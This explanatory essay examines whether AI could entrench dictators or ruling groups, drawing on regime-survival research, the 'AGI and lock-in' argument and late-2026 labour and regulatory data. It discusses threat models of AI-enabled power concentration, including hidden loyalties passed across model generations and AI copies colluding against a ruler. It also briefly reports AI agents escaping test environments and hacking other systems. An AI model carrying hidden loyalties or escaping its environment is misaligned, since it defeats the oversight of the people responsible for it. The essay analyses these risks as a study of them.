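A dictator's fall often leaves his regime in place. After Islamic extremists assassinated Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, in 1981, Hosni Mubarak, an officer from Sadat's inner circle, took over and governed with the same group. *New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) covers 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010. It treats a regime as ended only when the basic rules changed about who could lead and whose interests counted. About 45 per cent of leadership changes ended the regime, and fewer than a quarter brought democracy.

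The median regime lasted 14 years. Monarchies were the most durable, with about a 2 per cent chance of ending in any given year, compared with about 13 per cent for military regimes. Regimes built around one person lasted a median of 8 years, because few had a party or an army strong enough to carry on without the leader.

Personal rulers also have the most to fear from losing power. After leaving office, 69 per cent of them were exiled, imprisoned or killed, compared with 37 per cent of leaders who had ruled through a dominant party. They therefore rarely negotiate, and more than four-fifths of their regimes ended by force. Fewer than one in five forced endings led to democracy, compared with nearly three-quarters of endings without force. Geddes and colleagues warn that the conditions that produced personal rule may also explain why democracy rarely followed it. But a ruler who expects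 to die if he loses power has an obvious reason to buy automated guards that cannot desert him.

### Families that recovered after a revolution

The descendants of a fallen elite can also regain social status without regaining power. China's Communists took landlords' land around 1950, and during the Cultural Revolution they closed schools and persecuted people from formerly privileged families. Alesina, Seror and colleagues (2020) found in *Persistence Despite Revolutions* that these policies made people more equal for a time. But the grandchildren of the old elite now earn 16 per cent more than other Chinese people and have about 11 per cent more years of schooling. Their families had passed on skills and attitudes to work and kept useful connections among relatives. The old elite did not regain control of the government, and the Communist Party still rules.

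Slaveholders in the American South recovered in a similar way. About half of the region's wealth before the Civil War consisted of enslaved people, and emancipation cancelled all of it without compensation. Between 1860 and 1870, the wealth of white Southern households fell by 38 per cent at the median and by 75 per cent at the ninetieth percentile. *The intergenerational effects of a large wealth shock* (Ager, Boustan and Eriksson, 2021) compares slaveholders with white Southerners who were equally rich in 1860 but owned fewer slaves. The slaveholders lost more, yet their sons had almost caught up by 1900 and their grandsons had fully caught up by 1940.

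Ager and colleagues doubt that inherited business skill explains this, partly because the other families had been just as successful before the war. Marriage probably helped more. Slaveholders' sons tended to marry into slaveholding families that had lost less, and these ties could bring them investment and office jobs. Most planters had also kept their land. All of these families remained poorer than Northerners who had once been equally wealthy, so they regained their place only within the South, which had fallen behind.

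The economist Gregory Clark argues that family status lasts much longer than a few generations. Some of his evidence comes from rare surnames, which let him follow families without linking every parent to every child. In 1923 and 1924 the New York Times published the tax payments of more than 30,000 Americans. People with the rare surnames of the richer taxpayers were still almost three times as common among doctors in 2000 as one would expect, according to the Washington Examiner's *Research of historical surnames suggests social mobility is low for generations*.

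In *The inheritance of social status*, Clark used a family tree of 422,374 English people from 1600 to 2022 and found that the similarity in status between relatives fell by only 21% with each generation. If a family's advantage faded at that rate, about half would remain after three generations and a tenth after ten. Many economists had expected much faster change. Gary Becker and Nigel Tomes, for example, claimed in 1986 that almost all ancestral advantages disappear within three generations (quoted in Solon 2018, *What Do We Know So Far About Multigenerational Mobility?*).

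Critics object that surname studies measure only the average status of a group. Winthrops could do well on average for centuries while individual Winthrops rose and fell. A surname can also indicate ethnic origin, so the lasting status of a surname may partly reflect differences between ethnic groups. *Estimating Intergenerational Mobility With Grouped Data* (Torche and Corvalan, 2018) shows that surname results therefore cannot be compared with ordinary measures of mobility between parents and children.

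Clark's family tree avoids this problem, but researchers disagree about what causes the pattern in it. *Social Mobility and The Son Also Rises* (Reeves and Venator, 2014) criticises his assumption that families pass on an "underlying social competence", which nobody can observe directly. Clark thinks the English pattern fits genetic inheritance among people who marry others like themselves. *Hereditarian Fallacies?* is his reply to other researchers who accused him of such fallacies. Relatives share money, schools and neighbourhoods as well as genes, so a correlation between cousins cannot establish which of these causes it.

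Even if Clark is right about how long status lasts, a Vanderbilt descendant who becomes a doctor has status without ruling anyone. The Chinese and Southern cases are more useful for thinking about AI because they show how dispossessed families regained their position through schooling, work, marriage and, in the South, land. If AI made most human skills worthless, schooling and work would no longer help dispossessed or poor families rise. Ownership would matter more, and whoever owned assets when human work lost its value could pass on an advantage that other families had no ordinary way to overcome.

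### Death and succession

Death removes even rulers whom nobody can overthrow, but their regimes usually survive. Stalin had subdued everyone around him and held power until he had a stroke, and his regime lasted another 38 years. Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz, in *When Dictators Die* (2016), examined 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014 and found that the regime survived in 92 per cent of cases.

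Rulers' deaths have changed policy more than they have changed the ruling group. After Stalin's death, Khrushchev freed many of Stalin's prisoners, and within a few years of Mao Zedong's death, Deng Xiaoping was dismantling Mao's collective farms. AI could prevent such changes if it kept enforcing a dead ruler's instructions. If AI produced medicines that greatly extended life, the ruler could keep enforcing his policies himself. Goldstein and Salib accept that long-lived dictators could keep bad policies in place for longer, and count this as another reason to protect elections.

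AI would not entirely solve the problem of choosing an heir. A ruler who gives his heir real power risks being overthrown, but an heir without it may be unable to take over. Syria's Hafez al-Assad spent his last years removing people who might challenge his son Bashar, an eye doctor who became the heir only because his older brother had died. A ruler with an automated army would still have to decide when to give his heir command of it. If he did so early, the heir could use it to depose him. If he died before doing so, the army might be left without a commander, or under the command of whichever official reached the controls.

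A sick ruler is also in danger before he dies, because his supporters may desert him if they doubt he will live to reward them. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, include leaders' health when they estimate the risks of coups and revolutions. Machines that did not work for rewards would not have this reason to desert him.

### Coups and quarrels over spoils

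Svolik argues that coups happen because no court or other authority can make a dictator keep an agreement to share power with his allies. Their only protection is the threat to overthrow him. He tests that threat with small steps, such as dismissing a general or putting a relative in charge of the police. A rebellion might fail, and its leaders would probably die, so the allies may let each step pass. If he gets away with enough of them, he becomes too strong to challenge. Svolik thinks this is rare, because allies usually stop the dictator first, but it explains how rulers such as Fidel Castro, who governed Cuba for about half a century, became so secure.

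Each unit of soldiers that a dictator replaced with obedient machines would be one of these steps. It might be harder to notice than a dismissal, because officers could keep their titles and offices while losing control of the weapons. Once automation was well advanced, it would therefore weaken the threat of a coup. Before then, allies who saw what was coming would have a strong reason to act while they still commanded troops, so coups could become more frequent for a time and then very rare.

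A leader's allies have sometimes protected themselves with committees that meet regularly and follow written rules, which make it easier to see when the leader is taking more than his share. A politburo could ask for a record of whose orders each military system accepts, but it could enforce that demand only while its members could still remove the leader.

Allies also fall out over how to divide what they have won. Extra wealth from AI would make it easier to satisfy them with money, but a dispute over who commands the army cannot be settled that way. Automation could also leave the losers worse off. Military regimes have often given up power by agreement, partly because an officer who leaves government can go back to commanding troops. If machines had replaced the troops, he would have no career to return to and more reason to fight. As long as several people shared control, AI would probably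 leave conflict among allies in place as a cause of turnover, or strengthen it, and that conflict would end only if one of them won completely.

### Revolt and defeat in war

AI would weaken revolt more clearly than it would weaken any other cause of ruling groups losing power, because cameras can help the police stop crowds from forming and machines would fire on a crowd if ordered to. AI could therefore remove a danger to autocrats that had been growing while coups declined.

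Rulers may behave differently depending on whether AI first reduces the threat from the public or the threat from the elite. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue that leaders loosen their control when the public is the greater threat and tighten it when the elite is. A ruler with excellent surveillance and human generals would mainly fear the generals, so their theory predicts a harsher autocracy. A ruler with robot soldiers but poor surveillance would mainly fear the public and might make concessions. Governments already use AI for surveillance, while their armies still consist mostly of people, so for now AI makes the harsher outcome more likely.

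Foreign enemies removed only 16 of the leaders in Svolik's count, but they can bring down rulers who have little to fear at home. American troops overthrew Saddam Hussein in 2003, after his own officers had failed to do so for more than twenty years. In Syria, Bashar al-Assad survived an uprising and more than a decade of civil war with Russian and Iranian help. In late 2024, when both allies were busy with other wars, rebels took Damascus in less than two weeks because his army hardly fought. Machines that obeyed him might have kept fighting, but they would have needed spare parts and software, which his allies could have withheld.

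AI could make a country that falls behind more likely to lose a war, since a rival with better systems might win quickly. Automating an army also adds a weakness, because an enemy who finds one flaw in software shared by thousands of drones may be able to disable all of them quickly, whereas nobody could bribe a large human army that fast. War would stop threatening a ruling group only if its country had a lead that no rival could close, or weapons that deterred everyone from attacking. Nuclear weapons already give some governments much of that deterrence.

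### New sources of wealth

Long-distance trade made Venetian merchants rich enough to restrain their doges. AI is also creating new fortunes, so in the near term it strengthens this cause of turnover in ruling groups. Some of the people it enriches could challenge established politicians, or join them.

Whether this continues depends on who makes the next discovery. If a ruling group's own AI systems did nearly all the research, the group could claim most new industries before any outsider grew rich from them. If many people had access to good AI, one of them could still find a use for some material or piece of mathematics that the rulers had overlooked. Goldstein and Salib discuss whether useful ideas might eventually run out, which would end this threat to ruling groups. But they also cite an argument that discovering a field's basic laws can start a long run of inventions, as the theory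 of computation did for computer science.

### How much longer a ruler could last

Removing one cause of downfall tends to keep a ruler in power longer, which also exposes him to the other causes for longer. Suppose a ruler has a 6 per cent chance of losing power each year, and two-thirds of that risk comes from insiders. He has an even chance of lasting about 11 years. If loyal machines removed the danger from insiders and changed nothing else, his yearly risk would fall to 2 per cent and he would have an even chance of lasting about 34 years, long enough to cover the rest of most rulers' lives.

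To have an even chance of surviving for a thousand years, a regime would need a yearly risk of losing power of about 0.07 per cent, roughly a thirtieth of the rate Geddes and colleagues found for monarchies. AI could therefore keep a dictator in office for life by removing only the threat from his generals, but to make a regime permanent it would have to remove almost every cause of losing power.

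### The argument that AI could make a regime permanent

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and lock-in* that it would be technically possible for an institution built on artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any intellectual work people can) to pursue almost any goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

The argument starts from the premise that computers can preserve information almost perfectly, while people forget and their successors reinterpret what they were told. Suppose a computer keeps three copies of a yes-or-no instruction, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of damage in a year. If the computer follows the majority, the chance of error is about 3 in 10,000, falling to about 1 in 80 million with nine copies. Each year the computer can repair any damaged copies before checking them again.

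Storing a text perfectly would not be enough, because its readers can come to disagree about what it means, as American judges do about their constitution. An AI system could preserve an understanding of the founders' aims and apply it to cases they had never considered. Other systems could check its decisions and replace it with an earlier copy if it strayed from those aims. Unlike officials, these systems would not have to age, retire or train successors with ideas of their own.

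The institution would also have to survive its enemies, so Finnveden and colleagues assume a single institution with "uncontested military and economic dominance". They suggest that most of the world's powers might agree to create one and give it the means to defend itself.

Holden Karnofsky has argued that this could be the most important century in history, but in *Weak point in "most important century"* he called his own discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and said no thorough technical report supported it. Finnveden and colleagues later supplied much of the missing technical argument, but their argument mainly shows what such an institution could do once it existed.

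### Whether one institution could become unchallengeable

Goldstein and Salib object that no institution in history has been as dominant as the argument assumes. They conclude that the chance of lock-in depends less on what AI can store than on how one institution could get so far ahead of the others. They see no reason why the many groups that elections and divided government protect would agree to give up that protection for good. Groups that wanted a binding deal could use a contract or a law and make it as strong and long-lasting as they like.

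They add that the AI systems might not reliably obey the ruler. The ruler would have to satisfy or defeat any systems with goals of their own, much as Svolik's dictators must with their allies. Systems that owned almost nothing might even demand a share of the ruler's wealth, as the poor do in Acemoglu and Robinson's model.

History supports this objection less than it seems to, because no earlier ruler could copy his workers. Forethought estimates that by 2030 AI companies could afford to run millions or billions of AI workers, and argues that the leading project's advantage could grow quickly once AI did most AI research. One country might then dominate all the others without anyone's agreement. If a small group had seized power in that country, that group could effectively control the world.

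Whether a country could make a lead in AI permanent would depend heavily on the size of the lead and the country's willingness to use it. The nearest precedent is from 1945, when the United States had the world's only atomic bombs and about half of the world's industrial output. It did not use this advantage to stop other countries from arming, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years later. A country with far better AI might be able to make its lead permanent in four years, but its government would have to attack or coerce nuclear-armed rivals who could see what it was doing.

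Goldstein and Salib also doubt that fixed values would be a disaster, because markets can serve people well even when nobody in them becomes wiser or kinder. They may be right about values, but their argument is about agents who trade in well-governed democratic markets, so it gives no reason to think people would fare well under a dictator.

Their objection is convincing against confident predictions of permanent lock-in. It is much weaker against the possibility of entrenchment for a lifetime or several generations, which does not require world domination. North Korea's ruling family has held power since 1948, through two successions and a famine, even though the country is poor and has much stronger enemies. A ruler with nuclear weapons, automated police and machine soldiers could be just as hard to remove, even if a dozen other countries had equally good AI.

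### Whether loyal machines remove the danger from insiders

Rulers have often tried to protect themselves from insiders by recruiting guards with no other loyalties. In the 1240s the sultan of Egypt, al-Salih Ayyub, built an army of enslaved soldiers called Mamluks, whom traders had brought as boys from north of the Black Sea. They had no family or tribe in Egypt to support against him, and they served him well. But within months of his death they killed his son, and Mamluks then ruled Egypt until 1517.

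Machines that replace generals might have no ambition to seize power, but the people who build and update them could. In Forethought's example, the head of an AI company replaces his engineers with obedient AI systems, which build a hidden loyalty to him into the next generation of systems. Each generation passes this loyalty on, and eventually an army buys robots that have it. A president who dismissed his generals for fear of a coup and relied on these robots instead would give their supplier the power to carry one out.

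A ruler could buy AI systems from several suppliers and have the systems monitor one another, as dictators have long done with rival guard units. But he would then need enough of those suppliers to stay loyal, so he would again depend on a small coalition, this time of company heads instead of generals. He could build the systems within his own government, but then he would depend on the officials in charge of them. Having a trusted AI inspect all the others would leave him dependent on whoever had built that AI.

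The AI inspector might also have aims that nobody gave it, and later turn on the ruler. A human conspirator has to persuade others to join him, some of whom may reveal the plot, but copies of one AI system might join without being persuaded.

At first, therefore, automation would shift the threat of a coup from the hundreds of officers who could once have joined one to the few people able to change what the machines obey. A ruler can watch a small group more easily, but its members also need fewer accomplices to overthrow him. The threat would largely disappear only if he could verify for himself that the systems served him, and if they could then maintain and replace themselves without human help. AI safety researchers are trying to develop this ability to verify a system's real aims. If they succeed, the public could use it to expose hidden loyalties, but a dictator could also use it to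 confirm that the systems guarding him are loyal.

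## How far AI has replaced people by late 2026, and who controls it

AI could entrench a ruling group only if the group could do without most other people and few people controlled the AI that took over their work. Current figures suggest that people are still far from dispensable, but that control of the best AI is already concentrated.

### American employers still need workers

American employers shed 6,000 jobs in November 2026, although forecasters had expected them to add 86,000. *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (Sellers, 2026) reports that unemployment still fell from 4.1 to 4 per cent, partly because the labour force shrank by 178,000 people. Employers had 7.7 million vacancies in October, more than the roughly 7 million people looking for work. The economist Dean Baker says in *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (Xinhua, 2026) that there is almost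 no net immigration, so the recent average of 47,000 new jobs a month is probably enough to keep unemployment from rising.

However, workers were not in a strong bargaining position. Hourly pay rose 3 per cent over the year, while prices rose 3.7 per cent in the year to September. Unemployed people had been out of work for an average of 27.4 weeks, the longest average since 2021. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the weak hiring to high interest rates and inflation, which can hold wages down even if machines can't do the work.

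Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). That is about 5,000 a month in a country with roughly 160 million jobs. According to a Taiwanese news report (方, 2026, *聯準會：AI 投資推升經濟成長 恐加劇美國財富不均*), employers blamed AI for 121,401 of the 617,189 job cuts they announced from January to October 2026, more than twice as many as in all of 2025. But the monthly number of cuts blamed on AI fell from 38,579 in May to 1,265 in October.

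These counts can be too low or too high. They miss the jobs lost when a company quietly stops hiring. In June, Goldman estimated that AI's net effect was a loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries most affected. The counts also include people whom no machine replaced. Andy Challenger, whose firm compiles the monthly figures, said in April that money for jobs was going to AI even where AI was not replacing the jobs. A company that dismisses a designer to pay for computing has not automated the designer's work, and may have to hire another.

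At 11,000 jobs a month, it would take AI more than a century to displace one in eleven American workers. Goldman expects this to happen much sooner. Companies have usually waited for downturns to lay off workers they could replace with automation, and Goldman expects them to do so again (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). Low unemployment before a recession is therefore only weak evidence that AI cannot replace people.

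So far the damage to employment is concentrated in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry, and young workers in those fields have done worst. Goldman said in an October memo that the effects had spread to finance, telecommunications and administrative services (Wilkins, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, 2026). But the New York Fed found that firms in its region were mostly using AI to change work rather than cut staff (*Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs*, 2026).

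AI has made some manual workers more valuable. Construction linked to data centres employs 319,000 more people than expected from the industry's normal trend. Electricians and builders could delay the AI industry by striking, but they will lose much of this leverage when companies finish building the data centres.

### AI does more of the work inside AI companies

Replacement has gone furthest in the companies that build AI. Anthropic's model Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. The company based this estimate on ratings by its own models, and people still supervised the work.

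The difference between 90 and 26 per cent matters because writing code is easier to hand over than deciding what to build. Engineers who direct and check the work can still notice that a colleague is giving a model a hidden loyalty, and can refuse to help or tell the public. In Forethought's scenario, the head of an AI company replaces his engineers with obedient systems, which requires automating the directing and checking too. Claude's share of research leadership rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months, so engineers could lose their ability to intervene well before most people lose their jobs.

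### Why a falling labour share does not show AI's effect

Pay and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of American gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. At that level, 2026 would be the first year below half since records began in 1929, according to the International Business Times's *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). A different measure, covering nonfarm businesses, fell to a record low of 52.8 per cent in the second quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*.

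Most of the fall happened before companies had any AI capable of replacing office workers, so these figures do not establish that the process Drago and Laine fear has begun. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) includes a chart showing the business measure at 66.2 per cent in late 1960 and mostly between 54 and 57 per cent since 2010. The measure had therefore lost at least nine of the thirteen points by the 2010s.

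The decline since the pandemic is small by comparison. New York Fed economists put it at 1.6 points and found that it resembled earlier declines in how it followed the business cycle and how much came from shifts between industries. Garga and Olivei (2026) found in *Market Power, Technological Change, and the Post-pandemic Labor Share Decline* that technology explains part of it and that companies' growing market power, by itself, probably explains less. But "technology" includes every kind of automation. Workers' share fell across many industries, while only a quarter of American workplaces use AI, which suggests that older technology caused much of the decline. Gregory Daco, an economist at the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, likewise told Roytburg (2026), in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, that the productivity gains behind the decline largely predate AI.

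Workers' share of income also falls for reasons unrelated to machines. It falls whenever prices rise faster than wages, as they did during 2026. Many doctors, lawyers and consultants own their firms and take their pay as business profit, which lowers their taxes. Research discussed in econjared's *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?* attributes about a third of the long decline to this relabelling.

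The AI building boom can lower the labour share without making owners richer. Suppose an economy produces 100, of which 52 goes to workers and 17 to replacing worn-out equipment, leaving 31 for owners. If companies switch to computer chips that wear out faster, output might rise to 103 and replacement costs to 20. Workers still receive 52 and owners 31, but the labour share falls from 52 to 50.5 per cent because statisticians usually calculate it before deducting replacement costs.

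The labour share measures what workers receive, not what the economy would lose without them. If every American worker stayed at home tomorrow, far more than half of production would stop. The 2026 figures show that workers whom employers still need have become less able to bargain for pay. Unions, competition policy or a tighter labour market could still change that.

### Who pays for automation, and who will own it

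People also supply some of the money that pays for machines, through pensions and bank deposits. In Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, automation that replaces workers too quickly can undermine itself, because people without wages cannot save. The paper calls the point at which automation no longer needs workers' savings "breakaway". In simplified form, breakaway requires

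s × P ≥ I

where P is the income of those who own machines and AI, s is the share of it they save, and I is the investment that further automation needs.

Edhan and Hellman prove that automation can become self-financing while making a country poorer, provided it moves enough income to owners. Suppose national income is 100, split equally between workers and owners. Workers save 10 per cent of their income, or 5, and owners save 30 per cent, or 15. If further automation costs 20, it needs both groups' savings. If automation then raises the owners' income to 70 and cuts the workers' to 28, the owners save 21 and can pay for further automation alone, even though national income has fallen to 98.

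Workers' savings have never given them much leverage, since millions of savers rarely withdraw their money together. But breakaway would remove one more reason for owners to care whether the public had any income. Not all AI companies can cover their own costs yet. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 but made an operating loss of $567 million, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), so it still needs outside investors.

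How breakaway would affect ordinary people depends on who owns the AI. In the model, AI does a worker's job but is owned like a machine, so its earnings go to its owner. The richest tenth of American households hold nearly three-quarters of the country's wealth and the poorer half hold 2 per cent, according to figures attributed to a speech by Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve. If ownership of AI followed the same pattern, most people would lose their wages and receive almost nothing in return, but the same automation could leave them comfortable if shares were spread evenly.

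Edhan and Hellman also show why average pay would be a poor warning sign. Near full automation, total wages can shrink because few people have jobs, while the remaining workers earn more than before.

### A few companies lead, and one is built to stay under its founders' control

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest publicly available models. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from Chinese companies and are some months behind. The leading companies have stronger models that they have not released, so they are further ahead than their public models suggest.

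How much a lag of a few months matters depends on how fast AI improves. If the difficulty of the work AI can do doubles every year, a rival six months behind can do work about 70 per cent as difficult as the leader can. If it doubles every three months, the figure is 25 per cent. Open models could therefore stay the same number of months behind and still become less useful to a public that wanted to check or resist the leading companies.

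Barr described two possible outcomes in Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). If the companies keep competing, AI may become "a cheap and ubiquitous commodity", as the internet did. Otherwise, a few winning companies and their investors may collect most of the gains. Competition among three American companies and several Chinese ones still favours the first outcome, which is cheaper for customers. It does less to spread control, because each company can compete and still answer to very few people.

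Anthropic is the clearest case, since it published its control arrangements in October 2026 when it applied to sell shares to the public. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold the company's stock, elects most of the board. The seven co-founders control nearly everything else through a jointly owned holding company, which has a single share carrying 50.1 per cent of the vote (Fortune, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, 2026). Each founder has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth in Anthropic, and they can do so without losing that vote. Their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

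Such a structure is meant to stop investors from forcing the company to put profit before safety, and the trust does limit the founders. But the public cannot dismiss either the trustees or the founders. The structure also limits what proposals for a public stake in AI companies could achieve. A national fund could own half of Anthropic's ordinary shares, collect half the dividends and still lose most votes, unless the law creating the fund also changed the company's voting rules.

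### Governments can already stop a release

The American government showed in June 2026 that it could overrule an AI developer. An executive order that month invited developers to let officials examine their top models up to 30 days before release, but explicitly imposed no licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department nevertheless used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls this a licensing system in practice.

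Anthropic could do little to resist the order, because its American customers could have switched to OpenAI or Google. But the order's reach was limited, since taking a model off the market does not by itself stop a company from using it for research.

The episode is less reassuring about the government's own power. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about how it tests models. Officials who can hold back a model without publishing their reasons could favour friendly companies, as New York's legislators once did with bank charters. That power is dangerous even if nobody has abused it, because a later president would inherit it.

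The European Union has written more of its powers into law. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine their makers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). A company with revenue of $17 billion a quarter could be fined up to about $2 billion, though losing its European customers would probably hurt it more.

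Bloomberg reported in December that the Commission planned to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law exempts research, including this kind of testing. If they are right, Europe can control what companies sell there but has much less control over how they use their best systems privately. A hidden loyalty or an exclusive advantage would develop during that private use.

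### What voters refused in November 2026

AI needs land, water and a great deal of electricity, and local people can often refuse permission to build. This gave American voters a kind of leverage that earlier industrial workers had less use for. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states considered 41 local measures to restrict data centres. They opposed the industry in nearly every one, and the industry's only victory was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026).

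People didn't need to strike or have a job to cast these votes, so they could keep casting them in an automated economy. But the votes give them less leverage than the results suggest. When workers strike across an industry, an employer cannot get the work done elsewhere, whereas a company that 40 towns reject can build in another town or in Abu Dhabi. Refusal would slow the whole industry only if suitable sites and power supplies became scarce everywhere. The voters were also mostly worried about electricity bills, water and pollution, and a company could address all three concerns without giving up any control over its AI.

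National politics may matter more. Reuters reports that a backlash against the AI building boom partly decided the midterm elections, and Democrats will take control of Congress in January. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, compares three major proposals by members of Congress. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model goes on sale. The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast AI's abilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

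None of these proposals is law, and the president could veto any of them. They would also do more to protect the public from dangerous AI than from the people who control it. A regulator inside the Commerce Department works for the president, so it might help a president gain exclusive use of the best systems. That would be harder if evaluators also reported to Congress or the courts.

Discontent could push legislators to pass stronger laws, or bring to power a leader who promises to sweep away the existing institutions. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. People who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry were more likely to see politics as rigged, especially if they valued work for its purpose, companionship or status, though the survey cannot show that fear of AI caused the distrust. A fifth of workers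 would keep their jobs even if offered 120 per cent of their pay to leave, which suggests that a basic income might not placate everyone who lost a job.

### Who has the upper hand now

Governments currently have more power over AI companies than the companies have over governments. A company that defied an export order would face courts and police that it doesn't control. But companies know far more than officials about what their systems can do, and they choose what to build long before anyone in government sees it. Voters act more slowly than either, but they can still replace the government, which still depends on their work and taxes.

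The public's position is therefore stronger than warnings about AI sometimes imply, but much of that strength depends on conditions that could change within a few years. Several figures would show such a change.

| What to watch | Late 2026 | What would show a change |
|---|---|---|
| Demand for workers | 4% unemployment, 7.7 million vacancies | Output keeps growing while employment and vacancies fall for years |
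| AI's net effect on American jobs | About 11,000 lost a month in June | Losses many times larger that continue after a recession ends |
| Research that AI leads at Anthropic | 26% in August, under human supervision | Nearly all of it, with few people able to check |
| Open models' delay behind the best | Some months | More than a year, or developers stop publishing them |
| Government revenue from AI companies | A small part of company taxes | More than taxes on wages bring in |

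The revenue figure is a narrower version of the warning sign Drago and Laine proposed. Company taxes usually supply only about a tenth of American federal revenue, and a company that loses money, as Anthropic did in the third quarter, pays little tax on profits. A government would become dependent on AI companies long before they supplied as much of its revenue as oil does in a rentier state, particularly if one or two of them paid most of the money. It might then hesitate to repeat its June 2026 order to take a model off the market.

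Strikes would show sooner whether AI has weakened workers' leverage. If office staff or dockworkers walk out and their employer uses AI to keep operating, with production hardly falling and no need to settle, the workers have already lost their leverage. This is true even if they return to the same jobs and official statistics still count them as employed.
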